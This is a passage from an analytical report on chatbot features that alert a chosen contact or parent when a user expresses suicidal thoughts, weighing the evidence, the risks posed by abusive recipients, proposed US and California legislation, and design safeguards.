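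A confidential survey of people who have named an alert contact would measure this better than a count by OpenAI's reviewers of users who blame their contacts, because the count would miss everyone who keeps quiet about an abuser. Researchers could ask respondents how they are related to their contact and, separately, whether anyone close to them has hurt, threatened or controlled them. The survey would have to be large. If these users resembled English adults, a survey of 10,000 would include about 400 people with a recently abusive partner, enough to estimate the share who had named that partner to within about five percentage points. Only about 70 of the 400 would also have had suicidal thoughts in the past year, and for them the margin would be about 11 points. Domestic abuse services could also ask clients whether they have an alert contact and who it is.

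Not all of the 60 alerts would lead to injury. Some abusers would do nothing, some would respond kindly that night, and a few might call an ambulance that saves a life. No one can count the other 940 as successes without knowing whether alerts help people whose contacts mean well. The calculation also counts every alert as a separate case, although one woman could set off several if her husband keeps driving her to despair.

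### Why the sum is different for parents

Both numbers change when the recipient is a linked parent. The English survey covered abuse by partners among people aged 16 and over, so it doesn't measure the share of suicidal teenagers whose parents mistreat them.

Blake (2025), in *Coercive control puts children at risk of emotional abuse*, reports Australian research which found that children who grew up with domestic violence involving intimidation and control were almost four and a half times as likely as others to suffer emotional abuse from a caregiver, and twice as likely to develop a mental illness as adults. Mental illness raises the risk of suicide, but these figures don't measure suicidal thoughts in adolescence or prove that the parent's behaviour caused the illness. They suggest that many teenagers who are at risk from one parent have another parent who is also a victim. An alert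 to the mother may also reach the father if he reads her phone.

The second number depends less on the user's choice when the user is a teenager. An adult with a violent husband can try to name a friend, but a teenager's alerts can go only to a parent or guardian. Suppose, for comparison, that 200 of 1,000 alerts to parents (20%) concern teenagers whom a parent is abusing. If each of these teenagers lived with two parents, only one of them abusive, and either parent was equally likely to be the one linked to receive alerts, 100 alerts would reach the abuser. If controlling parents were more eager to supervise and were the linked parent in 80% of these homes, 160 would. If every one of these teenagers had only the abusive parent, like the invented 14-year-old Amara, all 200 would.

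Teenagers can refuse to link their ChatGPT account to a parent's, if the parent accepts the refusal, and this would lower these numbers. But a teenager who refuses can't name another adult instead, so the service would alert nobody in a crisis.

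## Do alerts to a trusted person help, and do they keep people silent?

OpenAI's "good adoption" refers to sign-ups, so it can't show whether the other 940 alerts in the illustrative calculation help. The closest evidence comes from programmes in which professionals enlist a suicidal person's relatives and friends, but those programmes give supporters much more than a message.

### Why telling someone could save a life

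Homan, Marciniak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of brief interventions and contacts after suicide attempt*, cite research in which 80% of people who died by suicide had contact with a health service within the previous year, and 44% within the previous month. Patients also drop out of care quickly, with only 35% attending a follow-up appointment within a week of leaving hospital. At night, a chatbot may be the only one a suicidal person tells.

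*AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer that the nonprofit Partnership on AI prepared for a March 2026 workshop, raises the idea that chatbots could act as "gatekeepers". In suicide prevention, these are ordinary people who learn to ask others about suicidal thoughts, persuade them to accept help and direct them to it. Unlike a helpline number on a screen, an alert also brings in someone who can drive over, stay the night and take the pills or the gun out of the house.

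But even experts can't tell which suicidal people will die. The primer quotes Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention centre, as saying that only three or four of every hundred people at high risk will kill themselves over the next couple of years. So most alerts, even accurate ones, will be about people who would have survived anyway. An alert may still spare them an attempt or a terrible night, but it also exposes all of them to whatever the recipient does next.

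### Teenagers who named their own supporters

Like Trusted Contact, the Youth-Nominated Support Team, a programme for teenagers leaving psychiatric hospital, lets the person at risk choose who will help. According to University of Michigan Medical School's *Youth-Nominated Support Team*, a mental health professional helps the teenager nominate adults, and a parent or guardian must approve each one. This may keep out unsuitable adults, but it would also let an abusive parent reject an aunt or teacher who knows about the abuse.

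According to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that rates social programmes, each adult in the main trial attended a session of about an hour on the teenager's condition and treatment, the warning signs of suicide, emergency services and how to talk with the teenager. For three months, the programme encouraged the adults to contact the teenager every week, and a specialist phoned them weekly to see how it was going. These calls gave the specialist a chance to notice within days if an adult was handling things badly.

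*Youth-Nominated Support Team for suicidal adolescents (Version 1)* reports no overall effect on suicidal thoughts or attempts in the programme's first trial, which involved 289 teenagers. That version lasted six months and let teenagers nominate one person of their own age. The second version lasted three months and let them nominate only adults.

The second trial enrolled 448 patients aged 13 to 17 from two American hospitals between 2002 and 2005. All had attempted suicide or had serious suicidal thoughts in the previous four weeks. Researchers randomly assigned 223 to the programme on top of their usual treatment and 225 to usual treatment alone. Those in the programme named 3.4 adults on average, from their families, schools and communities.

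According to Arnold Ventures' *Evidence Summary for the Youth-Nominated Support Team-Version II Program* (2019), suicidal thoughts had eased modestly more in the programme group after six weeks, but the difference had gone by 12 months. Over that year the programme had no clear effect on depression, drug use or suicide attempts.

King, Arango and colleagues searched national death records 11 to 14 years after the teenagers had joined the trial (*Association of the Youth-Nominated Support Team Intervention for Suicidal Adolescents*, 2019). Thirteen of those who had received only usual treatment had died, compared with two of those in the programme, which involved three months of phone calls. The death rate was 6.6 times as high without the programme (95% confidence interval 1.49 to 29.35). If the programme caused the whole difference, it prevented about one death for every 20 teenagers who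 took part.

There are good reasons to doubt that the programme reduced deaths. The confidence interval is very wide, and the researchers decided to compare deaths only after the original trial was over. Arnold Ventures warns that a trial with many outcomes can produce a false positive. The trial also doesn't show that the programme prevents suicide specifically. Of the 13 deaths in the usual-treatment group, eight were drug overdoses and three were confirmed suicides, compared with one suicide in the programme group. *Mortality in adolescents after therapeutic intervention for self‐harm* pooled 24 trials of treatments, some of them similar to the programme, and found no clear difference in deaths, with 6 among treated adolescents and 15 in the comparison groups.

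One plausible explanation is that the adults got teenagers to keep going to treatment. In the first year, those in the programme attended an average of 26.2 therapy sessions, against 22.5 in the other group, and twice as many had outpatient treatment for drugs or alcohol (12.1% against 6.0%). The extra drug and alcohol treatment would fit the difference in overdoses. But King and colleagues didn't establish how the programme might have worked, and they called for another trial.

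CrimeSolutions changed the programme's rating from "No Effects" to "Promising" after the mortality study. That seems fair, but it gives little reason to expect a similar benefit from an alert. If three months of patient encouragement kept these teenagers alive, a single message sent one evening would be a poor substitute.

### Names on a safety plan

A safety plan is a written list of things to do when suicidal thoughts get worse, which a patient usually draws up with a clinician. O'Connor, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The experiences of consumers, clinicians and support persons*, set out its usual parts:

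1. Recognise the warning signs of a crisis.
2. Try ways of coping alone.
3. Seek out company as a distraction.
4. Ask trusted family or friends for help with the crisis.
5. Contact mental health services.
6. Make it harder to reach anything lethal.

The patient decides whether to call the people on the plan, and can skip anyone they no longer feel safe calling. A woman with an abusive husband could list him to satisfy him and never call him. If she named him as her trusted contact for the same reason, OpenAI could alert him even if she would never call him herself.

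The evidence for safety plans is better in adults than in teenagers. O'Connor and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of six studies in which people with a plan showed less suicidal behaviour but not fewer suicidal thoughts. The psychiatrist Allan House thought the meta-analysis's conclusions were "too sanguine" (House, 2022, *Safety planning-type interventions for suicide prevention*). Albaum, Irwin and colleagues pooled five studies of younger patients and found no reduction in suicidal thoughts, attempts or returns to hospital (2025, *Safety Planning Interventions for Suicide Prevention in Children and Adolescents*). The studies were few and had a moderate to high risk of bias, so a benefit remains possible.

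Neither result shows the effect of listing a friend on its own, because the plans combine several kinds of help. Researchers also know little about what it is like to be that friend. O'Connor and colleagues found ten studies of people's experiences with safety plans, and only seven of the 243 participants were supporters.

Trials of brief professional contact give more reason to hope that a short message can help. Homan and colleagues reviewed 36 trials of brief therapy, phone calls, letters and similar help for adults who had attempted suicide. The odds of another attempt were 28% lower than in the comparison groups (odds ratio 0.72, 95% confidence interval 0.54 to 0.95). After the team adjusted for studies that might be missing, the odds ratio was 0.84 and no longer statistically significant. One of the trials tested a single phone call, which seemed to help a month after patients left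 hospital but not after three months.

So a small, well-timed contact may prevent some attempts. But in these trials a professional contacted the patient, whereas a third-party alert goes to a relative or friend, who has to provide the help.

| | Youth-Nominated Support Team | Safety plan | Trusted Contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the supporter | The teenager, with professional help and a parent's approval | The patient, usually with a clinician | The user, with nobody checking for pressure |
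| Preparation | A session of about an hour | Varies | Written advice |
| Who acts first in a crisis | Supporters are already in regular contact | The patient | OpenAI |
| Help for the supporter | Weekly calls for three months | Varies | Links to guidance and helplines |

The primer describes a "warm handoff", in which a professional connects the patient directly with the next source of help. It cites research in which this worked better than an electronic referral for adolescents with depression or anxiety. An alert is more like the electronic referral, since nobody brings the two people together or finds out whether they spoke. Participants at the March workshop thought companies had largely not solved the problem of warm handoffs from chatbot to human.

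### What people who have been suicidal asked for

The strongest support for the feature comes from the people it is meant to help. In focus groups that Ursula Whiteside and her colleagues held in 2026, some members of her peer support groups said they wanted to choose a contact in advance. Many sometimes turned to chatbots as well as to other people. Whiteside told NPR that they wanted "somebody that they could reach out to" when the thoughts became overwhelming.

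Those words describe a person the user would contact, and a safety plan or a button in the app could also provide such a contact. They don't necessarily mean that a company should contact that person when the user has chosen not to. Some members may have wanted the company to do this, since a person in despair may be unable to ask for help. Others might object if the difference were explained clearly.

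Whiteside expected the feature to suit people who, like her members, already know how much human connection can help in a crisis. Jennifer Lockman was less sure about everyone else, and doubted that a chatbot could get people past whatever stops them from reaching out. One advantage of an alert is that someone who thinks she is a burden doesn't have to ask for help. But if her brother leaves work and drives two hours to see her, she may take that as proof that she is a burden.

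### Fear of what happens after telling

The primer reports that many people hide suicidal thoughts from those who could help because they fear forced hospitalisation, and that some avoid helplines for the same reason. It gives particular weight to "active rescue", an emergency intervention against the person's will, such as a police visit. Members of minorities may also fear police violence. The primer calls this a catch-22, because the measures meant for people in the most danger can stop them from revealing that danger.

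This account draws on published research and on conversations with clinicians, companies and people who have been suicidal. It shows that the fear exists, but gives no figure for how many people stay silent because of it. OpenAI also acknowledged the privacy concern in August 2025, when it said that, to respect users' privacy, it wasn't referring self-harm cases to the police.

A text to a sister is much gentler than a police visit, but it can lead to one, because OpenAI advises contacts to call emergency services if they fear immediate danger. A user who fears the police may therefore fear the alert, even if she trusts her sister.

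Survivors of abuse have further reasons to stay silent. Mandatory reporting rules require some professionals to tell the authorities about abuse, even without the victim's consent. A victim who knows this has to weigh the help she might get against what her partner will do when officials arrive. The New York client who put up with harassment and the Australian patients who avoided mental health care were making similar calculations. Researchers heard about these people from professionals, whose accounts explain why someone might say nothing but can't show how often it happens.

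At least one experiment has tested whether people change what they disclose depending on the response they expect. *Effectiveness of emergency department-based and initiated youth suicide prevention interventions* describes this 2012 trial by King. Before young people filled in a questionnaire about suicide risk, staff told some of them that they would get more in-person follow-up. The researchers predicted that this group would report less risk. The groups' answers about suicidal thoughts differed by only 0.13 standard deviations, and the confidence interval (−0.12 to 0.38) included zero.

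That is mildly reassuring about a conversation with hospital staff, but the trial was too small to rule out a modest effect. It also provides very little evidence about a message to a husband.

### Does it help that the user opts in?

Making alerts opt-in removes most of the risk that they will silence people who are free to refuse them. A user who doesn't want anyone told can leave the feature off and keep talking to ChatGPT, a choice people don't have under mandatory reporting. A user who signs up may even speak more openly if it comforts her to know that someone will come.

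A person who freely chose a contact can still be deterred from confiding in ChatGPT. The point of choosing in advance is that she may want different things when she is calm and when she is in crisis. She may think in May that her sister should obviously know, but by October be so ashamed and exhausted that she says nothing to ChatGPT to keep her sister from finding out. ChatGPT's warning that it may notify the contact respects her right to know, but it comes when she is most likely to stop writing.

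Making enrolment optional doesn't protect someone who is pressured to enrol. For Ruth, who is already careful about what she types, Trusted Contact works much like a mandatory report to the man she fears.

A simple sum shows what is at stake. Take 100 enrolled users who would have told ChatGPT they were suicidal if no alert were possible, and suppose that 20 of them now keep quiet. At most 80 can benefit from an alert, and 20 lose whatever good the conversation would have done. If silence harms a person as much as an alert helps one, the benefit is still four times the harm. If silence does four times as much harm, the two cancel out. In general, alerts come out ahead only if

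(1 − *s*) × *b* > *s* × *c*

where *s* is the share of people who fall silent, *b* is the average benefit to each person who still speaks, and *c* is the average harm to each person who doesn't. Even a favourable average could hide serious harm to a minority, because for someone like Ruth *b* is likely to be negative.

### How to measure both effects

OpenAI can't tell from its own records whether someone has recovered or is keeping silent, so researchers would have to ask people directly, somewhere their contacts couldn't see the answers.

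A trial could recruit adults with recent suicidal thoughts through clinics and peer support groups. A trained worker would first see each person alone and ask about abuse. Everyone would then write a safety plan that names a trusted person. Half, chosen at random, would also make that person their trusted contact in ChatGPT. Because both groups would have somebody to call, any difference between them would show the effect of the alert link.

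Over the next year, interviewers would ask both groups about suicide attempts, hospital treatment and whether the trusted person had helped. To measure silence, they would ask whether participants had been suicidal without telling any person or chatbot. The researchers should report this as a share of everyone in each group. Comparing only participants who had been suicidal could mislead, because the alerts might have changed who became suicidal.

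The trial would need about 1,850 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a benefit, if 10% of the group without alerts attempted suicide during the year and alerts worked as well as the professional contacts in Homan and colleagues' review. About 1,400 in each group would be enough to detect a rise in silence from 30% to 35%. If a fifth of participants dropped out, as in the second Youth-Nominated Support Team trial, the researchers would have to recruit about 4,600 people in total. They would need more if few participants set off an alert, and far more to detect a difference in deaths. The 10% and 30% are assumptions that a pilot study could replace.

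To protect participants, such a trial would exclude people whose partners were pressing them to enrol, so it couldn't measure how alerts affect them. If domestic abuse services asked clients who their alert contact was, they could also ask whether that person had insisted on the role, what the client had stopped telling ChatGPT as a result, and whether she had found anyone else to tell.

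## What changes when the recipient is a parent?

A parent has powers over a child that a husband like Colin can only take by force. The law lets parents decide where the child lives and, in most cases, what treatment she gets, and it makes them responsible for keeping her safe. If a 14-year-old is suicidal, a parent can lock away the medicines, drive her to hospital and sign the forms. An aunt or a family friend could do some of this but would soon need the parent's permission. Most parents would want to know that their child was suicidal, and would find it hard to forgive a company that knew and didn't tell them.

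If the parent is the danger, the same authority leaves the child with fewer ways to escape. She can't easily move away, and she depends on the parent for food and money. She may also have no say in who gets the alert. Even if the service lets her refuse a link, the parent may own the phone.

Some parents who have never hurt anyone could also be dangerous recipients. A father who has always been kind may throw his son out on learning that he is gay. A suicide alert doesn't mention sexuality, but any parent who gets one will ask what is wrong, and a truthful answer may reveal what the child has been hiding.

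### Apple's plan to notify parents

Apple faced this problem in August 2021, when it announced a feature to protect children from sexually explicit photos in its Messages app. Software on the child's phone would check pictures that the child sent or received, blur any that looked explicit and show a warning. If the child was 12 or younger, a parent could also choose to be notified when the child went ahead and viewed or sent the picture, and the child would be told this before deciding. Teenagers would get the warning, but their parents would not get a notification.

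Apple's notifications were more cautious than today's chatbot alerts. Parents had to turn them on, whereas ChatGPT's are on by default once the accounts are linked. Apple also left teenagers out. A younger child could avoid a notification by leaving the picture alone, but a suicidal teenager can avoid an alert only by not telling the chatbot about their suicidal thoughts.

Critics still objected. Kendra Albert, a lawyer at Harvard's Cyberlaw Clinic, warned that the notifications would get queer children beaten or thrown out of their homes, and predicted that the software would flag photos of gender transitions. More than 90 civil society groups signed an open letter organised by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights organisation in Washington. They argued that Apple was assuming that the "parent" account belonged to a real parent with a healthy relationship with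 the child. They wrote that an abusive adult might manage the family's accounts, and that LGBTQ young people with unsympathetic parents were at particular risk.

In September 2021 Apple postponed the feature, and in December it released a version that didn't notify parents at any age. Instead, a child who sees the warning can choose to message an adult they trust. In 2023 Apple extended the warnings to videos and other apps and turned them on by default for children under 13, but it didn't bring back the notifications. It isn't clear how much the argument about abusive parents influenced the company. The letter also criticized a separate plan to scan photos for known images of child abuse, which caused most of the public anger.

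Apple's solution relies on the child to ask for help. That is reasonable for an unwanted photo, because a child who tells nobody will usually come to no immediate harm. But a suicidal child may die that night if nobody knows, and alerts exist largely for people who won't ask for help themselves. A chatbot company therefore can't simply copy Apple, although it could offer the same choice before a crisis becomes acute.

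### Alerts from school software

Many American schools use software such as Gaggle or GoGuardian to scan what pupils write and search for on school accounts and laptops. When the software finds signs of self-harm, violence or sexual content, it alerts school staff, who may then call the parents. The staff can talk to the child and may know the family, so they have a chance to think before telling the parents. Chatbot alerts to parents lack this step, because the companies' reviewers know only what the child has typed.

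Even so, some school alerts have exposed pupils' secrets. For *Hidden Harms* (2022), CDT surveyed about a thousand pupils in grades 9 to 12 across the United States. Among those whose schools used monitoring software, 13% said that they or someone they knew had been outed because of it. Among LGBTQ pupils, the figure was 29%. The overall figure rose to 19% in CDT's 2023 survey.

The words "someone they knew" make these percentages hard to interpret. If one pupil is outed, twenty classmates can truthfully answer yes, so the share of pupils outed must be much lower than 19%. LGBTQ pupils probably know more LGBTQ classmates, which would explain some of the gap between the two figures. Some answers must also be based on rumour, and the headline figures don't separate pupils outed to their parents from those outed to teachers. Still, the surveys make it unlikely that this happens in only one or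 two schools.

Reporters have since found individual cases. In 2025 the Associated Press and *The Seattle Times* examined Gaggle alerts from schools in Vancouver, Washington, after the district accidentally gave them access to almost 3,500 unredacted documents. They found at least six students who were potentially outed to school officials after writing about being gay or transgender or about distress over their gender. They also described a student in Durham, North Carolina, whose unsupportive family learned from an alert that the student was LGBTQ.

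Monitoring may also make pupils more guarded. In a 2021 CDT survey, 58% of pupils agreed that they didn't share their true thoughts or ideas because they knew they might be monitored online. They were describing monitoring in general, so the figure doesn't show how many would hide suicidal thoughts from a chatbot that might tell their parents.

School staff told researchers at RAND, an American research institute, that some alerts had helped them find students in serious danger. But the researchers concluded in 2023 that there was little firm evidence of either benefits or harms.

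### What parents want to know

Parents who take part in research tend to want more alerts. In *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots*, Driscoll, Chen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 parents of children aged 6 to 18. They showed the parents 12 short exchanges between an invented child and a chatbot, written by a language model. The team had picked exchanges that seemed realistic and harmless at first sight but still worried some parents. In one, a child asked whether they could climb on the roof to see the stars better.

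Most of the parents wanted an immediate alert, such as a text message, when their child asked about a sensitive or potentially worrying topic. If a question about the roof qualifies, a service that satisfied these parents would send far more alerts than OpenAI or Meta does. Their wish is understandable, since many parents know little about what their children do with chatbots. Driscoll and colleagues cite a Common Sense Media survey in which 64% of parents didn't know their teenager had used generative AI.

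In *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*, Yu, Mohi and colleagues (2025) compared parents with experts in developmental psychology. After five pilot interviews, they spoke to eight parents and 13 experts in the United States between May and August 2025, usually for two to three hours each. They counted anyone who was both a parent and an expert as an expert. The participants read parts of real conversations that 11 users aged 13 to 21 had donated from Character.ai, a service where people chat with invented characters.

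Parents tended to react to a single event, such as one mention of suicide or flirting, while experts looked for a pattern over time. Many parents wanted to hear about sex, drugs, bullying or disturbing role-play as well as crises, and one asked to be told about "even the most minor conversation". The experts mostly wanted to involve parents only in a crisis, such as explicit suicidal thoughts or repeated self-harm, and to offer hotlines or professional help in other cases. They thought that teenagers would avoid a service that reported on them, and that some parents would overreact or wouldn't know how to respond.

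Parents and experts were closer on suicide itself. One parent wanted "a text right now so I can help my child". One expert thought that any mention of suicide should be reported, as it would be in a counselling session. Another would suggest a hotline after a passing mention and tell the parents if it became a pattern. The study doesn't support a claim that experts oppose telling parents about a suicidal child. The experts' caution is more relevant to the wider alerts that parents asked for.

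Both groups thought an alert should give the parent some context and advice on what to do, without simply handing over the raw conversation. Context would help a loving parent begin a difficult talk, but a hostile parent would learn from it what the child had been hiding. Some participants recognised that even a chatbot that directly contradicted parents on gender or sexuality could put a young person at risk.

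### What child safety practitioners fear

Dangerous parents were more prominent in Cha and colleagues' interviews with practitioners. This may be partly because the practitioners were thinking about children in trouble, whereas the parents in the other two studies were probably thinking about their own children. Each practitioner read two or three invented conversations, which the researchers had based on records of real harm, including a database of child abuse and neglect cases. The 12 conversations chosen for the study covered risks such as abuse, bullying and eating disorders.

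The researchers warned that a monitoring guardian could be the perpetrator, and their interviews suggest why a company might fail to notice. One practitioner said that young people often play down what is happening to them to protect themselves, and "will run away" from a label such as abuse or neglect. A reviewer who expects a teenager to accuse her father in plain words may therefore miss the abuse.

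Another practitioner advised against telling children that school staff must report abuse. Staff do have to report it, but she expected that saying so would frighten children out of asking for help. Warning a child that a parent may get an alert could have the same effect, but leaving out the warning would mean alerting the parent without the child's knowledge.

None of the three studies interviewed children. Cha and colleagues point out that research on young people often requires a parent's consent, and that those at the highest risk are the least likely to take part. Children may also withhold sensitive information if nobody can promise them confidentiality. So researchers know much more about what willing parents want from alerts than about what children with abusive parents would want.

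Yu and colleagues cite an analysis of children's online reviews of parental control apps. In 76% of the reviews, children gave the app one star, and some reported that the app had damaged their relationships with their parents. Annoyed children are more likely to write reviews, so most children may not feel as strongly.

### The bills before the US Senate

OpenAI and Meta chose to alert parents, and several American bills would require companies to do so. The clearest example is the U.S. Senate's *CHAT Act 2.0*, which Republican Jon Husted and Democrat Andy Kim proposed in July 2026. It covers chatbots made mainly for education, companionship or therapeutic conversation. It excludes chatbots for productivity and research, so it might not apply to ChatGPT.

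The bill would require a minor or their parent to give contact details for a parent or guardian when opening an account for someone under 18. If the minor later expressed suicidal thoughts to a companion or therapy chatbot, the company would have to notify the parent or guardian "without unreasonable delay". The bill defines suicidal ideation as any dialogue in which the minor expresses thoughts of self-harm or suicide, so one passing remark could trigger a notification. This standard is closer to what parents told Yu's team than to the crisis threshold most of the experts preferred.

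The bill has no exception for abusive parents. It doesn't allow the company to tell another adult instead, or require it to warn the child first. Amara, the invented 14-year-old, wrote that her father would kill her if he found out. If she wrote this to a companion chatbot, the bill would require the company to notify him, unless she had another guardian. Congress could add an exception, since some American health and finance rules already make exceptions for suspected abuse.

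A child with one safe parent would have a little more protection, because she could give that parent's contact details and the bill doesn't require the company to check them. Minors could also delete their conversation histories. But companies would have to give parents controls to monitor and limit a child's use, which might undo both protections.

The bill would allow minors to use therapy chatbots only under the supervision of a licensed medical or mental health professional. The company would still have to notify the parent about a minor's suicidal thoughts, and the bill would give the professional no power to stop the message, even if they had begun to suspect the father of abuse.

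The U.S. Senate's *CHATBOT Act* (2026), a separate bill, also covers general-purpose chatbots. Two Republicans, Ted Cruz and John Curtis, and two Democrats, Brian Schatz and Adam Schiff, introduced it in April. It would let children under 13 use a chatbot only through a family account. Teenagers would need a parent's consent, and the parent could choose whether to set up a family account for them.

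Under the bill as introduced, a parent with a family account could read "a full record of the conversations" and use tools to analyse them. The parent could also get an alert when the child or teenager tried to bypass or disable certain controls, such as time limits. ChatGPT's parental controls, by contrast, don't let parents read conversations. If the bill became law in this form, a father with a family account could read what his daughter had written about him instead of guessing from a short alert.

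Parents would decide whether a teenager has a family account, and a controlling parent has the most reason to want one. A parent could also withdraw consent at any time, and the company would then have to suspend, delete or otherwise disable the teenager's account. A father who disliked what his daughter was telling a chatbot could cut her off from it this way. As introduced, this bill also has no exception for abuse.

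That version didn't require alerts about suicide. On 5 August 2026 the Senate Commerce Committee approved an amended version. Companies would have to refer suicidal minors to crisis resources and, if the minor was connected to a family account, notify the parents, according to Cruz's remarks in the committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*. In an undated end-of-year appeal to Congress, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) said that the bill still needed a vote in the full Senate.

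A third proposal, Schiff's SAFE KIDS Act, would require companies to offer crisis resources and promptly notify parents when a minor is at risk of imminent harm, including from suicidal thoughts or self-harm (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). Depending on how the final text defines "imminent," the requirement could exclude the passing remarks that the CHAT Act 2.0 would cover.

### State laws and California's proposal

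Most states with companion chatbot laws take a different approach. According to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026), twelve states had enacted such laws by mid-2026. All twelve require companies to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and to make reasonable efforts to refer those users to services such as the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline. Georgia's and Washington's requirements also cover self-harm related to eating disorders, and Connecticut's and Rhode Island's also cover threats to other people.

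A referral is much safer for someone like Amara because her father doesn't hear about it, but it helps only if she calls. A teenager who has decided not to tell anyone can close the message, and a loving parent at home won't know that the teenager needs help.

California may combine the two approaches. A 2025 state law, SB 243, already requires companion chatbot companies to refer suicidal users to crisis services. From July 2027, companies must also report the number of referrals each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, according to ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026). If lawmakers also asked for the number of alerts to parents, the public could at least see how often companies send them.

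A newer bill, SB 1119, would add alerts, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the 25 June version, *SB 1119* (2026). If a child's account was linked to a parent's, the company would by default have to notify the parent within 12 hours when the account showed a substantial risk of certain harms. It would also have to tell the parent promptly if the child changed or disabled a parental control. For the risk alerts, the company would have to explain to the child in suitable language that a parent might be notified.

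The bill defines those harms as ones "proximately caused by the use of a companion chatbot". Read literally, this might not cover a girl who is suicidal because of her father and tells the chatbot about it. A company worried about being sued would probably alert him anyway. The committee's summary mentions no exception for an abusive parent. The state Senate had passed the bill 39–0, and it was before the Assembly committee on 1 July.

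The main proposals differ as follows:

| | CHAT Act 2.0 | CHATBOT Act | California's SB 1119 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert about suicide | Required for companion and therapy chatbots, without unreasonable delay | Added in committee, for linked family accounts | Within 12 hours if accounts are linked and there is a substantial risk of a covered harm |
| Access to conversations | Controls to "monitor and limit" use; no explicit right to transcripts | Full record for parents with a family account, in the bill as introduced | None listed in the committee's summary |
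| Alert if the child disables controls | Not required | Available to parents with a family account, in the bill as introduced | Required |
| Explanation to the child | Not required | Not required in the bill as introduced | Required if accounts are linked |
| Exception for abusive parents | None | None in the bill as introduced | None listed in the committee's summary |
| Latest status | Introduced in July 2026 | Approved by committee in August 2026; awaiting a vote in the full Senate | Passed the state Senate; before an Assembly committee in July 2026 |

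### The arguments for and against

Supporters point out that many parents don't know what their children tell chatbots. Introducing the CHATBOT Act, Cruz argued that the technology had left many parents "in the dark" (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cruz, Schatz, Curtis, Schiff Introduce New Bill Giving Parents Control*). Kim gave a similar reason for the CHAT Act 2.0, saying that parents want "peace of mind that our kids will be okay" (Office of Senator Husted, 2026).

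The CHATBOT Act has unusually broad support. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Schatz's CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor* lists the American Federation of Teachers, the America First Policy Institute and the American Counseling Association among its backers. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, calls the bill flawed but approves of letting parents tailor a chatbot to their own child. It prefers this to bans or age checks because families differ.

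Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argues almost the opposite in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (Mullin, 2026). He objects that every company would have to build the same monitoring system and offer it to parents of 17-year-olds and much younger children alike. He adds that the stored conversations would attract hackers and lawyers, and that someone could gain access to them through "family disputes". EFF wants regulators to use existing law against unsafe products and let parents choose a service with monitoring if they want one.

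Industry groups object to SB 1119 for other reasons. California's Chamber of Commerce and its allies consider it too prescriptive and burdensome, and TechNet, a trade association, says it overlaps with the state's existing law.

Hardly anyone mentions abusive parents in these arguments. EFF's mention of "family disputes" comes closest. ITIF suggests that AI companions in roles like teacher or therapist should have to report abuse, as those professionals do. Such a report would presumably go to the authorities, but an alert about the same child's suicidal thoughts could still go to the parent she had accused.

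The best argument for telling parents about a suicidal child doesn't justify giving them every conversation. A parent can take the pills out of the house without knowing that his daughter has a girlfriend. Lawmakers could require alerts about serious danger but not full records, which would protect many children whose parents are hostile but not violent. It wouldn't protect Amara, because her father would be dangerous as soon as he got the alert.

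The research these bills call for might not reveal such cases. The CHAT Act 2.0 would commission a study of self-harm, emotional dependency and the exploitation of minors, but not of what happens after parents get an alert. The CHATBOT Act, as introduced, would have federal auditors at the Government Accountability Office report on how well family accounts work. They would have to consult parents, companies, child safety advocates and academics, but not the children whose conversations the parents could read.

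## How should joining, the message and leaving be designed?

A company could build many of the safeguards an alert link needs into its screens, messages and settings without a new law. The bills in Congress concern children, but the safeguards discussed here are mainly for adults, who choose their own contact. The evidence comes mostly from phone plans, login records and clinics for abuse survivors.

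### Joining

OpenAI advises users to choose someone they know well, such as a relative or close friend. It could add that the contact doesn't have to be a partner or anyone the user lives with. Most people would still choose the same contact, but some would realise that they could choose someone else.

The milder sentence is probably a better default than a firmer one that recommends someone outside the home. The firmer one would let Ruth, the invented wife whose husband Colin told her to name him, show Colin the screen and blame the company for her choice. But it would be bad advice for many users, because a loving husband in the next room can lock up the pills sooner than a friend across town. Nobody has tested the wording, so the case for the milder sentence rests on surveys of how many suicidal people have abusive partners.

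A service could also ask whether anyone is pressing the user to enrol. Colin may be standing behind Ruth while she fills in the form, and an honest answer then could put her in danger, so it would be safer to ask later, at a moment he can't predict. ChatGPT gives a contact a week to accept the invitation, and during that week it could ask every new user whether the choice was their own and whether they feel safe with the contact. Because everyone would get the question, Colin would learn nothing from seeing it on Ruth's phone. The next screen should look the same whatever she answers.

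Clinicians can ask such questions in private, as Warshaw and Tinnon advise, but software can't detect who else is in the room. A man who knows about the question can demand to see the answer, or answer it himself. The question would identify some coerced enrolments and take everyone else a few seconds. The company shouldn't treat a reassuring answer as proof that the user consented freely.

If Ruth reports pressure, cancelling the enrolment would expose her, because Colin is expecting his invitation. The service could instead fake the enrolment. Colin would accept the invitation and appear in her settings as her contact, but the service would never alert him. This resembles Freed and colleagues' untested idea of feeding harmless data to an abuser's spyware.

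Such a decoy has several costs:

- The service would be deceiving the contact, who might be a decent person.
- A user could choose the decoy in a bad week, forget about it, and later miss an alert she would have wanted.
- Colin could test the link by typing suicidal messages on Ruth's phone and waiting. If nothing arrived he might suspect her, although he couldn't be sure, because real alerts also fail to arrive.
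- Once decoys became widely known, abusers would start asking about them.

OpenAI could reduce the deception by telling all contacts when they join that they may not hear about every crisis and that the user can limit alerts without telling them. This would also help kind contacts who might otherwise assume that the user is safe because they haven't received an alert.

### While the link stands

Every user should be able to open a short, plain list of the people who can receive alerts about them. For each person, the list should show when the link began, what information an alert would include, any alerts already sent, and what that person would learn if the user removed them.

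The record of past alerts would help Ruth if Colin claimed that he heard from OpenAI whenever she complained about him. She might also notice an alert from an evening when she hadn't used her phone. Lesley Nuttall and colleagues at IBM included combating gaslighting in their five principles for technology that resists coercive control. A dated record helps with this because Ruth doesn't have to rely on her memory or on Colin's account.

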